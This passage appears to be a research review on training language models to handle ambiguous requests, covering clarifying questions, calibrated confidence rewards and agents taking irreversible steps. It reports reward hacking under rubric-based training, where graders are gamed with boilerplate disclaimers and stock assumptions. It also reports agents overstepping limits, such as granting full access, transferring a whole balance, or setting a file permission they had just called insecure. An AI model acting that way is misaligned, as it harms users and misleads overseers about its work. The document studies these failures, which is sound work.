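The highest single reward, 99.3, goes to a guess that happened to be right, so Berant and colleagues average the reward for each sequence of actions over all the interpretations. They choose the sequence with the best average, which here is asking and then answering. They use the individual rewards only to choose the wording the model learns, by keeping the best conversation that followed this sequence for each interpretation.

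The second step can also improve the questions the model asks. In one PACIFIC conversation, the user asks in which year "transition costs and project assets" were below 100 million, but the table lists that item under two categories. The trained model asked which category the user meant, while the untrained model asked what "less than 100 million" meant and then got the answer wrong.

After one round of training, the reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was 2.03 with averaging and −11.54 without it. On PACIFIC the difference was small, 45.75 against 44.80. Lucky guesses probably don't explain most of the AmbigQA gap. Accuracy was slightly higher without averaging (18.35 against 17.26), so the model must have lost reward by using extra questions and words, and a model that guesses uses few of either. Picking the single best conversation also favours whatever the model tries most often. Before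 training, it asked a question in 67% of conversations about ambiguous questions and listed several answers in 64%.

The published algorithm calculates the averages only after discarding conversations whose final answer barely overlaps with the correct one. This order could weaken the protection against lucky guesses, because the discarded conversations include wrong guesses, and the guesses that remain would look more reliable than they were. In the first AmbigQA round, 66% of conversations fell below the overlap threshold. A developer who rebuilds the method could avoid this problem by calculating the averages before discarding any conversations.

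### What the trained policy gained

The table gives results on ambiguous questions, averaged over all nine combinations of costs.

| Model | AmbigQA reward | AmbigQA F1 | PACIFIC reward | PACIFIC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the costs | −34.49 | 16.16 | 11.46 | 55.28 |
| Prompted to estimate each action's reward first | −20.11 | 16.44 | 33.00 | 50.04 |
| Always answers | 1.32 | 14.33 | 42.44 | 52.25 |
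| Always asks, then answers | −9.59 | 16.30 | 45.48 | 62.70 |
| Always lists | −46.48 | 15.67 | −21.39 | 54.63 |
| Trained policy | 6.63 | 19.94 | 54.32 | 65.73 |
| Best actions chosen in hindsight | 15.81 | 23.13 | 65.24 | 73.89 |

The prompted model's very low reward on AmbigQA comes largely from its long answers, since ten words lower the reward by 50 points at the highest setting. The same model fine-tuned only on its own best direct answers is a more demanding comparison, and it earned 3.64. So a little under half of the trained policy's gain over always answering could have come from phrasing answers better. On clear AmbigQA questions, the two fine-tuned models scored almost the same, at 31.36 and 30.99.

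The gains were larger on PACIFIC, where the assistant has the financial table and can use the user's reply. Making the untrained model ask first raised its F1 by 10.5 points on ambiguous PACIFIC questions, but by only 2.0 on AmbigQA, where it had to answer from memory. With a penalty of 2 for each question asked, the gain on AmbigQA barely offset the penalty.

The trained policy asked for clarification on 40% of ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 26% of clear ones. On PACIFIC, the rates were 43% and 21%. Training may have encouraged some of the needless questions, because α was 0 in about a third of the conversations, where an extra question carried no penalty.

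The F1 scores also give partial credit to some wrong answers. Berant and colleagues give an example of a good clarifying question about when Frontier took over Verizon's business in California. After the user's reply, the trained model answered "April 1, 2017". The correct date was April 1, 2016, but two of the three words match, so the answer would score about 67 out of 100.

### Whether the model responds to the costs

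The next table shows how often three models asked questions and how often they listed several answers on AmbigQA as the costs rose. Both Gemini models were given the costs in their prompts but had no special training.

| Model | Asks when a question costs 0, 2, 20 | Lists when a word costs 0.1, 0.7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 54.8%, 42.7%, 18.3% | 28.9%, 14.6%, 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6%, 34.2%, 49.6% | 24.4%, 22.0%, 25.3% |
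| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9%, 29.8%, 22.4% | 67.4%, 64.9%, 58.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive. Gemini 3 Flash moved in the right direction but still listed answers in most conversations when each word cost 5 points. Its F1 on ambiguous questions was 30.55, well above the trained policy's 19.94, yet its reward was −19.93. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond to costs better without training. (In this comparison, the paper gives the trained policy's reward on clear questions as 41.28, which is its F1. The main results give the reward as 31.36.)

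The trained policy also handled penalties not used in training. When the researchers set a penalty between two training values, the policy asked questions and listed answers at rates between those for the two values.

It is easier for the model to change its actions at the right overall rate than on the right questions. Berant and colleagues identified the questions for which the best actions change when α rises from 0 to 20. The policy made the correct change on 45% of these questions in AmbigQA and 62% in PACIFIC. When β rose from 0.1 to 5, it correctly started or stopped listing in only 9% of the cases that called for it on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC. The AmbigQA result was no better than that of the untrained model when prompted to estimate the rewards. The researchers think training had less to build on for listing because the original model produced worse examples of it than of asking.

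### Rewarding complete lists

Another way to improve multi-answers is to reward the list directly. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with only the accepted answers as supervision. For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, the share of accepted answers that the list covers. For a clear question, it is precision, the share of listed answers that are correct.

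*A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for both kinds of question. If at least one answer is right, the reward is 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1), where F1 counts whole answers instead of words. The table compares the two rewards.

| Question | Answers listed | Recall or precision | *A²Search* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accepted answers | One right | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Two accepted answers | Both right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
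| Two accepted answers | Both right, three wrong | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One accepted answer | One right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One accepted answer | One right, one wrong | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| One accepted answer | One right, four wrong | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Saparina and Lapata's reward doesn't penalise padding on ambiguous questions. The *A²Search* reward does, but a model loses only 0.13 by leaving out one of two accepted answers. The 7-billion-parameter *A²Search* model, which can search Wikipedia, averaged 1.51 answers per question across eight benchmarks. Its answer-level F1 on AmbigQA was 48.1, compared with 44.6 for a model trained on the same questions with one accepted answer each.

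Saparina and Lapata tested their method on Abg-CoQA, the reading-comprehension set on which other methods asked too often, and on Ambrosia, where the model turns a question into a database query. In the table, "balanced" means the researchers repeated ambiguous examples until they outnumbered clear ones three to one.

| Test and model | Ambiguous: accepted answers found | Ambiguous: all found | Ambiguous: listed answers that are right | Clear: right answer found | Clear: listed answers that are right |
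|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA, prompted | 62.3% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| Abg-CoQA, trained, balanced | 78.1% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| Abg-CoQA, trained, not balanced | 45.8% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Ambrosia, prompted | 22.5% | 3.8% | 30.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Ambrosia, trained, balanced | 82.4% | 74.1% | 77.5% | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| Ambrosia, trained, not balanced | 49.4% | 9.2% | 85.0% | 84.5% | 81.7% |

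The balanced model found many more of the accepted answers, but it still listed too many answers to clear Abg-CoQA questions. Its precision on those questions was 40.7%, almost the same as before training, even though precision was the reward for clear questions. The mix of training examples also affects how strongly training discourages listing. When clear questions dominated the training data, as they do in the original dataset, precision doubled but the model rarely found every answer to an ambiguous question.

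Another possible cause is the Abg-CoQA reward, which measures word overlap and uses the best match for each accepted answer. Repeating a name in different wording can therefore raise the score. In one published output, the story mentions Hilary Duff's husband, Mike Comrie, and their son Luca, and the question is "What is his name?" The model listed "Mike Comrie", "Luca", "His name is Mike Comrie", "Unknown" and "Comrie". Ambrosia's reward runs the query and compares the results, so the model has less to gain from rewording.

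The method also provides rare evidence on whether the interpretations a model states match its answers. Three annotators checked 30 ambiguous examples from each dataset, and judged that the interpretation fitted its answer about 90% of the time on Abg-CoQA and 92% on Ambrosia, although the model had never seen an example of a correct interpretation. Writing interpretations also did little harm to coverage, since a version trained to give only answers found 78.9% of the accepted answers on Abg-CoQA. A model can apparently learn to state its interpretations when trained on answer data alone, which would be useful for training provisional answers. The study didn't test whether users read the interpretations.

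### What the steerable policy leaves out

OpenAI's guidelines, as *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces them, say that making an assumption the user can correct may be better than asking a trivial question. Berant and colleagues' assistant has no separate action for making such an assumption.

The simulated user's instructions also make it pointless for the assistant to state its assumption. In one example from the instructions, the user wants the year the first Harry Potter book came out in the UK, and the assistant replies, "I think you mean when the movie came out, and that was in 2001." The user is supposed to return "2001" as the final answer, even though the assistant has clearly stated a wrong assumption.

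The method also needs a way to set the penalties. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from users' preferences or feedback but leave that for later work. The reward counts only the words in the final answer, so the 22-word clarifying question in the Frontier example gets the same penalty as "Which takeover?" That is clearly wrong when the question is spoken aloud, and penalizing the words in questions as well would fix it.

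The experiments treat all interpretations as equally likely, as the double-turn method does. The averaging formula already has a weight for each interpretation, so a developer could replace the equal weights with estimates of how often users mean each one.

The model could also provide its own estimates. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three answers with a probability for each. On a medical dataset, its coverage score was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. However, its first answer was less accurate, at 0.43 against 0.55. On questions with missing evidence, its probabilities tended to add up to one even though the right answer was usually not on the list. These probabilities describe how likely each answer is to be correct, so training a model to estimate what users mean would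 require data showing which interpretation people intended.

### Adding a provisional answer as a fourth action

A fourth action would be to answer under a stated assumption. The training conversations could follow the labelling procedure proposed earlier. In that procedure, simulated users hold different interpretations in realistic proportions and notice a wrong assumption at rates measured with people. A user who notices would send a short correction, like the user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, and the assistant would answer again. The correction and the words in both answers would reduce the reward.

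The averages would have to cover differences in whether users notice an unstated assumption, as well as differences in what they mean. Otherwise, an answer that silently assumes one interpretation could end up in the training data as a good example because one attentive user happened to correct it.

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "How do I reset my password?" Of those who ask this, 80% mean their email account and 20% mean the payroll system. Each set of instructions takes 40 words, and stating the assumption adds seven. As in earlier examples, 30% of misunderstood users notice the error if the assistant doesn't state its assumption, and 90% notice if it does. A correction and a question carry the same penalty because each takes one extra message. The penalties are among those that Berant and colleagues used.

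| Cost of a question, cost of a word | Silent commitment | Provisional answer | Ask | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0.1 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 76.0 | **92.0** |
| 2, 0.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | **70.0** | 44.0 |
| 20, 0.7 | 55.1 | **56.5** | 52.0 | 44.0 |

The best response is different in each row. The assistant should list both sets of instructions when the penalty for words is low, and ask when the penalty for questions is low. When both penalties are high, it should give a provisional answer, though this is only slightly better than silently committing to one interpretation.

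That last result would not appear in the existing training setup. If users never corrected an answer, the provisional answer would score 4.9 points less than the silent commitment because of its seven extra words. If users could make corrections but both accounts were treated as equally likely, asking would score highest, with 52.0 points to the provisional answer's 40.5.

The simulated user should also be less obliging than the one Berant and colleagues used. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests assistants with cooperative, vague and contradictory users whose patience varies, and the same types of user could write the corrections. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered clarifying questions were more likely to leave a mistake uncorrected if it was about something the assistant had asked, so the simulated user should notice mistakes about those details least often.

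The assistant also needs practice with the correction turn. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that models tend to patch their earlier work after a clarification and can carry over parts of the old assumption. Explicitly telling them to discard earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request helped. Someone who meant the payroll system should get complete payroll instructions, with no steps left over from the email instructions. The final score should depend on this, because a score based on word overlap could still give a mixed answer most of the points.

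ReST trains the model only on the model's own responses, so the first round should require each of the four actions in some conversations. It should also include written examples if the model's provisional answers are poor.

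## Matching expressed confidence to the chance of being right

An assistant that has to choose between guessing, listing answers and asking needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. If it estimates 95% when the true chance is 60%, it will guess too often, even if the developer has set the penalties carefully. Rewarding only right answers doesn't correct the estimate, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model was sure of. Several training methods therefore also score the model's stated confidence. Experiments with these methods compare confident answers with doubtful ones or with abstention, almost always on questions with one accepted answer, so the results apply more to doubt about facts than to doubt about what a user meant.

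### A penalty that makes honesty the best policy

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between a stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, so training subtracts it from the reward. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

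$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's choice of *q* affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The table shows this for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and compares the squared penalty with one equal to the unsquared gap.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain gap |
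|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Training the model to minimize the absolute gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) would teach it to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong, because full confidence then gives the smallest average gap.

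Used alone as a reward, the Brier penalty lets a model avoid any loss by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence. A model that states its confidence accurately still loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.21 at 70% but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets.

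Adding 1 to the reward for a right answer removes the flaw. An honest model then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. But this works only if the Brier term has a weight of 1 or less. With a weight of 2, an honest model's reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and one half. Tan and colleagues tested that weight on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, after removing some of the passages. Accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training for correctness alone. A developer who strengthens the calibration term to make confidence more honest may instead teach the model to give up on difficult questions.

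### A threshold for answering

A model can also show its confidence by deciding whether to answer at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests grade them like exams, where a blank earns no more than a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose putting a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). For a model with confidence *c*, answering is then worth

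$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty for an error is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for 0.75, which doesn't fit its formula.) A model that is 80% confident gains an average of 0.2 points by answering at a threshold of 0.75, but loses an average of 1 point at 0.9.

Rescaling the threshold rule's rewards and adding them up over all thresholds gives a reward based on the Brier score. Multiplying the rewards by 1 − *t* doesn't change when the model should answer, but a right answer now scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*. A model with a confidence of 0.7 should answer at every threshold from 0 to 0.7. Adding up its rewards over those thresholds and doubling the total gives 0.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one. These equal 1 point for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one,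 minus the Brier penalty. Tan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which some thresholds count for more than others. A developer who cares mostly about high-stakes requests could give the upper thresholds more weight and still have a reward that favours honesty.

### Training a model to state its confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which uses correctness minus the Brier penalty as the reward. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and then state its confidence. For one set of training questions, they removed none, one or both of the passages needed for the answer, so that the model had reason to be unsure of some answers.

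*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic score instead. If the model states confidence *q*, the reward is log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The average reward is also highest when *q* matches the true probability of being right, but extreme overconfidence is penalised much more harshly. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 4.6, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Because the logarithmic penalty has no limit, adding a point for correctness wouldn't reliably stop the model from answering wrongly on purpose. The researchers avoid this problem by having the model answer first and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treat the answer as fixed and train only the confidence number.

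| Method and test | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| RLCR, six datasets outside its training | 0.46 → 0.21 | 53.9% → 56.2% |
| RLCR, trained and tested on maths | 0.26 → 0.10 | 72.9% → 72.7% |
| *Rewarding Doubt*, TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| *Rewarding Doubt*, medical questions outside its training | 0.45 → 0.11 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
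| *Rewarding Doubt*, common-sense questions outside its training | 0.28 → 0.29 | 68.6% → 71.6% |

The starting point for RLCR is the same model trained for correctness alone, and for *Rewarding Doubt* it is the model before this training.

Both methods greatly improved calibration on familiar kinds of question with almost no loss of accuracy. More calibration error remained on unfamiliar kinds, and calibration didn't improve at all on the common-sense questions. A developer who wants calibrated answers to underspecified requests should therefore include such requests in training.

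Asking a model to reflect more on its uncertainty improves calibration much less than training it with a calibration reward. When Damani and colleagues had the correctness-trained model analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, and wrote less than half as much as it did with the analysis. On TriviaQA, *Rewarding Doubt* also did far better than PPO-M and PPO-C, the two corrections for overconfident reward models, which had errors of 0.33 and 0.36.

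### Putting the required confidence in the prompt

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) trains one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user puts in the prompt. An earlier attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. The paper traces this failure mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

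Suppose four responses in a group are wrong and four abstain. At a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and at 0.9 they are −9 and 0. GRPO normalizes both pairs to advantages of −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The penalty's size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. A developer who states the penalty for asking a question in the prompt, as Berant and colleagues did, would face the same problem with GRPO whenever a group contained only two different rewards.

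The new method, RLEC, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This exposes training to the very large penalties at high thresholds, so RLEC gradually scales down the rewards at those thresholds during training. In a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

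The model responds to the threshold but doesn't always meet it, since 81% is well short of 90%. The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. A model trained only for correctness missed by the same amount, but the RLEC model lost fewer points overall because it abstained more. RLEC scored better overall than RLCR at 30 billion parameters and worse at 4 billion. Unlike RLEC, RLCR needs an outside rule to turn its confidence figure into a decision.

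### Judging words by what a listener does

People mostly read words rather than confidence figures. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in the wording of five commercial models, some of which sounded more confident when they were wrong. Numbers can also mislead, because listeners treat round numbers as approximate. "About 60%" therefore suits a rough estimate, while "63%" implies a precision the model may not have. The stakes also affect how people interpret words. For example, they take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia.

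Two methods from 2024 trained a model's wording through its effect on a listener. In LACIE, by Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, one model answers and another plays a listener who judges how confident the answer sounds. Preference training then favours right answers the listener trusts and wrong answers it doubts. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a calibration error of 0.12 for LACIE on TriviaQA, higher than the 0.02 for their own method, but LACIE trains the model to express confidence in ordinary language rather than as a number. Neil Band and colleagues extended the idea to whole paragraphs. A reader uses the text to forecast the answers to related questions, and the model's reward depends on how good those forecasts are.

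Listener-based training suits provisional answers better than scoring stated confidence does. The answer "Taking this as the men's team: two" contains no confidence figure or word to score, but a listener can still accept the number or object that they meant the women's team. The listeners in these two methods judge whether a claim is true, and neither method gives them an intended meaning that the answer might miss. Training provisional answers this way would require a listener with a hidden intended meaning, as in the labelling procedure proposed earlier, who overlooks mistakes about as often as people do.

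### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the fact

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that the user means Louisville's men's team and 90% sure of its championship count for either team. The chance that its answer is right for the user is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. An assistant trained with any of the confidence rewards above might report that figure accurately, but the user still wouldn't know what to do about it. Looking up the men's record would raise the chance only to 0.70, whereas it would rise to 0.90 if the user said which team they meant. The answer "Two, assuming you mean the men's team" therefore helps the user more than "I'm not sure", because it identifies the larger doubt. If the two probabilities were swapped, the product would still be 0.63, but the better answer would be "Two, I think, though the count is worth checking."

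Stating the assumption also changes which claim a grader should mark. At a threshold of 0.75, the model shouldn't answer just "two", because that is right for this user only 63% of the time. "If you mean the men's team, two" is true 90% of the time, so it meets the threshold. But if the grader checks only whether such conditional statements are true, the model could pick an interpretation that hardly anybody intends, simply because the answer under that interpretation is certain. The reward must also depend on how likely the interpretation is.

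None of the training methods described here separates doubt about what the user meant from doubt about whether the answer is right. RLCR trains the model to give a single confidence figure, and Damani and colleagues note that their theory doesn't distinguish kinds of uncertainty. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobiles. They say such cases fall outside their definition of an error because nobody can judge them from the prompt and response alone.

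A developer can test which of the two doubts an existing confidence figure measures by asking for the model's confidence in "two" and, separately, in "none", the answer for the women's team. If the figures describe the chance of giving this user what they want, they should add up to about 0.9 (0.63 + 0.27). If they describe only the facts, the total should be about 1.8. Damani and colleagues used a similar sum to look for contradictory confidence and treated totals above 1 as overconfidence. That is reasonable when only one answer can be right, but not when the question is ambiguous.

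A developer could train the model's confidence in its interpretation separately from its confidence in the fact by having it state both and applying a Brier penalty to each. The data would need to include what each user meant, and the grader would check whether the fact is correct under the interpretation the model answered.

Adding both penalties to a reward for serving the user would bring back the incentive to fail on purpose. Suppose the interpretation is right with probability 0.7 and the fact with probability 0.2. An honest attempt scores 0.14 − 0.21 − 0.16 = −0.23 on average. A deliberately wrong fact with zero confidence in it scores −0.21, which is slightly better. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids this because the answer is already fixed, so the model can't change it to improve its confidence score. The developer would train the answers with one reward and the two confidence figures with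 another, then check whether the wording of the answers reflects the figures.

### How a policy can game its qualifications

A policy can look calibrated while expressing the same confidence in every answer. Suppose half of all requests have a 90% chance of a right answer and the other half have a 36% chance. A policy that says "63% confident" every time has a calibration error of zero, because it is right 63% of the time overall, but the user can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. The Brier penalty is higher for this policy, averaging 0.233, compared with 0.160 for one that reports 90% and 36%. Developers should not judge training by calibration error alone.

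Qualifications in words have no such protection. If a grader checks for a stated assumption, the policy can pass by adding "assuming you mean this in the usual sense" to every answer. This is a particular risk when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model with rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Three frontier models then compared the medical answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

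This happened even though the grader used in training agreed with the judges on about 92% of criteria. The problem was worse with a weaker grader. Early in medical training, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. The weaker grader's mistakes included giving credit for claims that the response only implied and for text that was only roughly on topic. A grader that makes these mistakes would probably also accept a vague assumption in place of a specific one.

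Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics explain much of the remaining problem. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a heading or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. They note that a policy can satisfy the safety criteria with boilerplate disclaimers. The evidence is only correlational because they didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

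The same mechanism should apply to hedging, because a stock assumption is as easy to add as a stock disclaimer. The effect may be smaller, though, since much of the damage came with long answers full of extra claims, some of them false, and a needless assumption adds only a few words. The study didn't measure stated assumptions or hedges separately, so it gives no estimate of how often a policy would learn to add them where they don't belong.

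In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a simple defence in which the reward ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step, so no single trick earns a reward every time. The ignored criteria are the same for all responses to a prompt. The table shows how a stronger judge scored a model with 8 billion parameters on tests outside its training.

| Training | Medical: best score | Medical: late in training | Science: best score | Science: late in training |
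|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and did little for the best score. Without it, many responses late in training had become repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropping similar criteria together, so that a near-copy couldn't keep rewarding the same habit, helped a little more. In the medical test, the largest gain at this model size was on criteria about taking account of context, where the pass rate rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. Those criteria are the closest this study comes to underspecified requests, but the gain nearly disappeared in a model half the size.

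Dropout probably wouldn't stop a policy from adding stock assumptions. Ignoring the criterion "states its assumption" half the time means a stock assumption earns points less often, but the policy never loses points for including one. The rubric also needs a penalty. For every ambiguous request where it rewards a specific assumption, there should be a clear version of the request where it deducts points for any assumption.

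### Two checks on a qualification

The developer first checks whether the model's wording changes with the actual uncertainty. To do this, the developer sorts test requests into four groups, based on which interpretations people judge likely and how accurately the model answers each disambiguated version over about 20 attempts.

| | The model usually has the fact right | The model often has the fact wrong |
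|---|---|---|
| One likely interpretation | Plain answer | Doubt about the fact |
| Several likely interpretations | Stated assumption | Stated assumption and doubt about the fact |

The developer then counts how often each kind of wording appears in each group. A policy that states an assumption for 80% of requests with several likely interpretations and 75% of requests with one has learned to state assumptions largely regardless of ambiguity, even if the 80% looks good by itself. Each assumption should also be specific enough that someone who reads only that sentence can identify the request it came from.

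The second check is whether removing the qualification changes what a listener does. People who meant a different interpretation each see one of three versions of the answer: the original, one with the qualification deleted, and one with a stock phrase such as "assuming I've understood you correctly". If 70% of them object to the original, 30% to the shortened version and 35% to the one with the stock phrase, stating the specific assumption accounts for nearly all of the extra objections to the original. If only 35% object to the original, the specific assumption is no more effective than the stock phrase. With 100 people per version, differences of less than about 14 percentage points could be chance. People whose meaning the assistant guessed correctly should see the three versions too, because a qualification wastes their time if it leads them to verify a right answer.

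Both checks are worth repeating during training, since a policy can start well and then get worse. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 of 600 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. A developer who watched only the training judge's score would have kept the final model instead of the better one from around step 240.

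## Stated assumptions and irreversible steps in agent work

If a model misunderstands a question about basketball, the user gets one wrong number. The same kind of misunderstanding can do more harm when the model is an agent, which uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, because the agent builds on its first guess. Suppose a user writes, "Send the accountant last year's travel costs." The agent takes "last year" to mean the calendar year, although the company's financial year ends in March. It selects receipts, adds them up in a spreadsheet, writes a summary and emails it. If the user corrects the agent right after it selects the receipts, it only has to select them again. If the correction comes after it has written the summary, it also has to redo the spreadsheet and the summary. Once it has sent the email, someone outside the company has the wrong figures.

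The cost of a correction, *r* in the earlier formula, therefore rises with every step that depends on the guess, and once the agent takes the last step, a correction can no longer undo the mistake. While the agent is choosing receipts, it may only need to state its assumption in a sentence, but it may need to ask the user about the same assumption before it presses "send".

### How easily the user can undo a step

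| Kind of step | Example | What undoing it takes | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the original untouched | Writing a draft, editing a copy | Throwing the result away | Go ahead, and state the assumption with the result |
| Changes something but keeps the old version | Moving files to a dated folder | One command, if the user has been told | Go ahead, state the assumption and say how to restore the old version |
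| Uses a lot of time or money | A long report, an hour of computing | Paying for it again | State the assumption before starting, and ask if two interpretations are about equally likely |
| Gives other people access | Sharing notes, publishing a page | Withdrawing access, though somebody may have read it | Choose the narrowest access that does the job, or ask |
| Allows no return | Sending an email, paying, deleting permanently | Not possible | Prepare the step, show exactly what will happen, and ask unless the request settles every detail |

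An agent can often move a step higher in this table by making it easier to undo. For example, it can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or copy a folder before changing it. This is usually less trouble for the user than answering a question.

Reading a file can have irreversible consequences even though it doesn't change the file. If the file contains passwords and the agent passes them to an outside service, the user can't undo the disclosure, so the step counts as sharing.

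### Agents that carry on regardless

Computer-use agents operate a desktop by clicking and typing, so a wrong guess can affect the user's files and accounts. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models for blind goal-directedness, their term for the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 of which were ambiguous or left out details. The other 60 either turned out to be harmful once the agent saw the content involved, or asked for something contradictory or impossible. The agents worked on a virtual computer for up to 15 steps. A language model then judged whether each agent set out to do something undesirable and whether it finished doing it.

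Across all tasks, the agents set out to do so 80.8% of the time and finished 41.3% of the time. On the ambiguous tasks, the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%. In one ambiguous task, a user wanted to share notes with someone they didn't know well and didn't give an access level. GPT-4.1 left the setting at its default, "Full Access". In another, the request didn't make clear the amount of a bank transfer or the account, and GPT-4.1 sent the entire $2,350 in the checking account.

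These rates don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use, because the researchers dropped tasks that didn't reliably provoke the behaviour and told the judge to flag doubtful cases. Most of the agents also had no proper way to ask a question. Their instructions allowed them to reply only with program code or a code word for waiting, giving up or finishing, and OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview was told not to ask for confirmation because the user wouldn't be watching. So the test mostly measures whether agents carry on or give up. Still, an agent that can't ask can choose view-only access, which the user could easily widen later.

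A reminder to consider safety and privacy and to reflect before each step helped some models much more than others. On the ambiguous tasks, it cut the share of undesirable actions that Claude Opus 4 finished from 46.7% to 16.7%, but GPT-5's share rose from 50.0% to 53.3%. Some agents described the problem and then went ahead. With a similar reminder, o4-mini wrote that a file permission was insecure, named a safer one, and set the insecure one anyway. A grader that checks only whether an agent mentions a risk or an assumption would have given o4-mini credit.

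### Which missing information does most damage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 command-line and office tasks. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may read or change) were either ambiguous or missing. The researchers paired five models with four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's tools and memory, and ran each pairing three times on every version of every task, for 20,160 runs.

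| Request | Finishes the task | Respects the constraints | Does both | Asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
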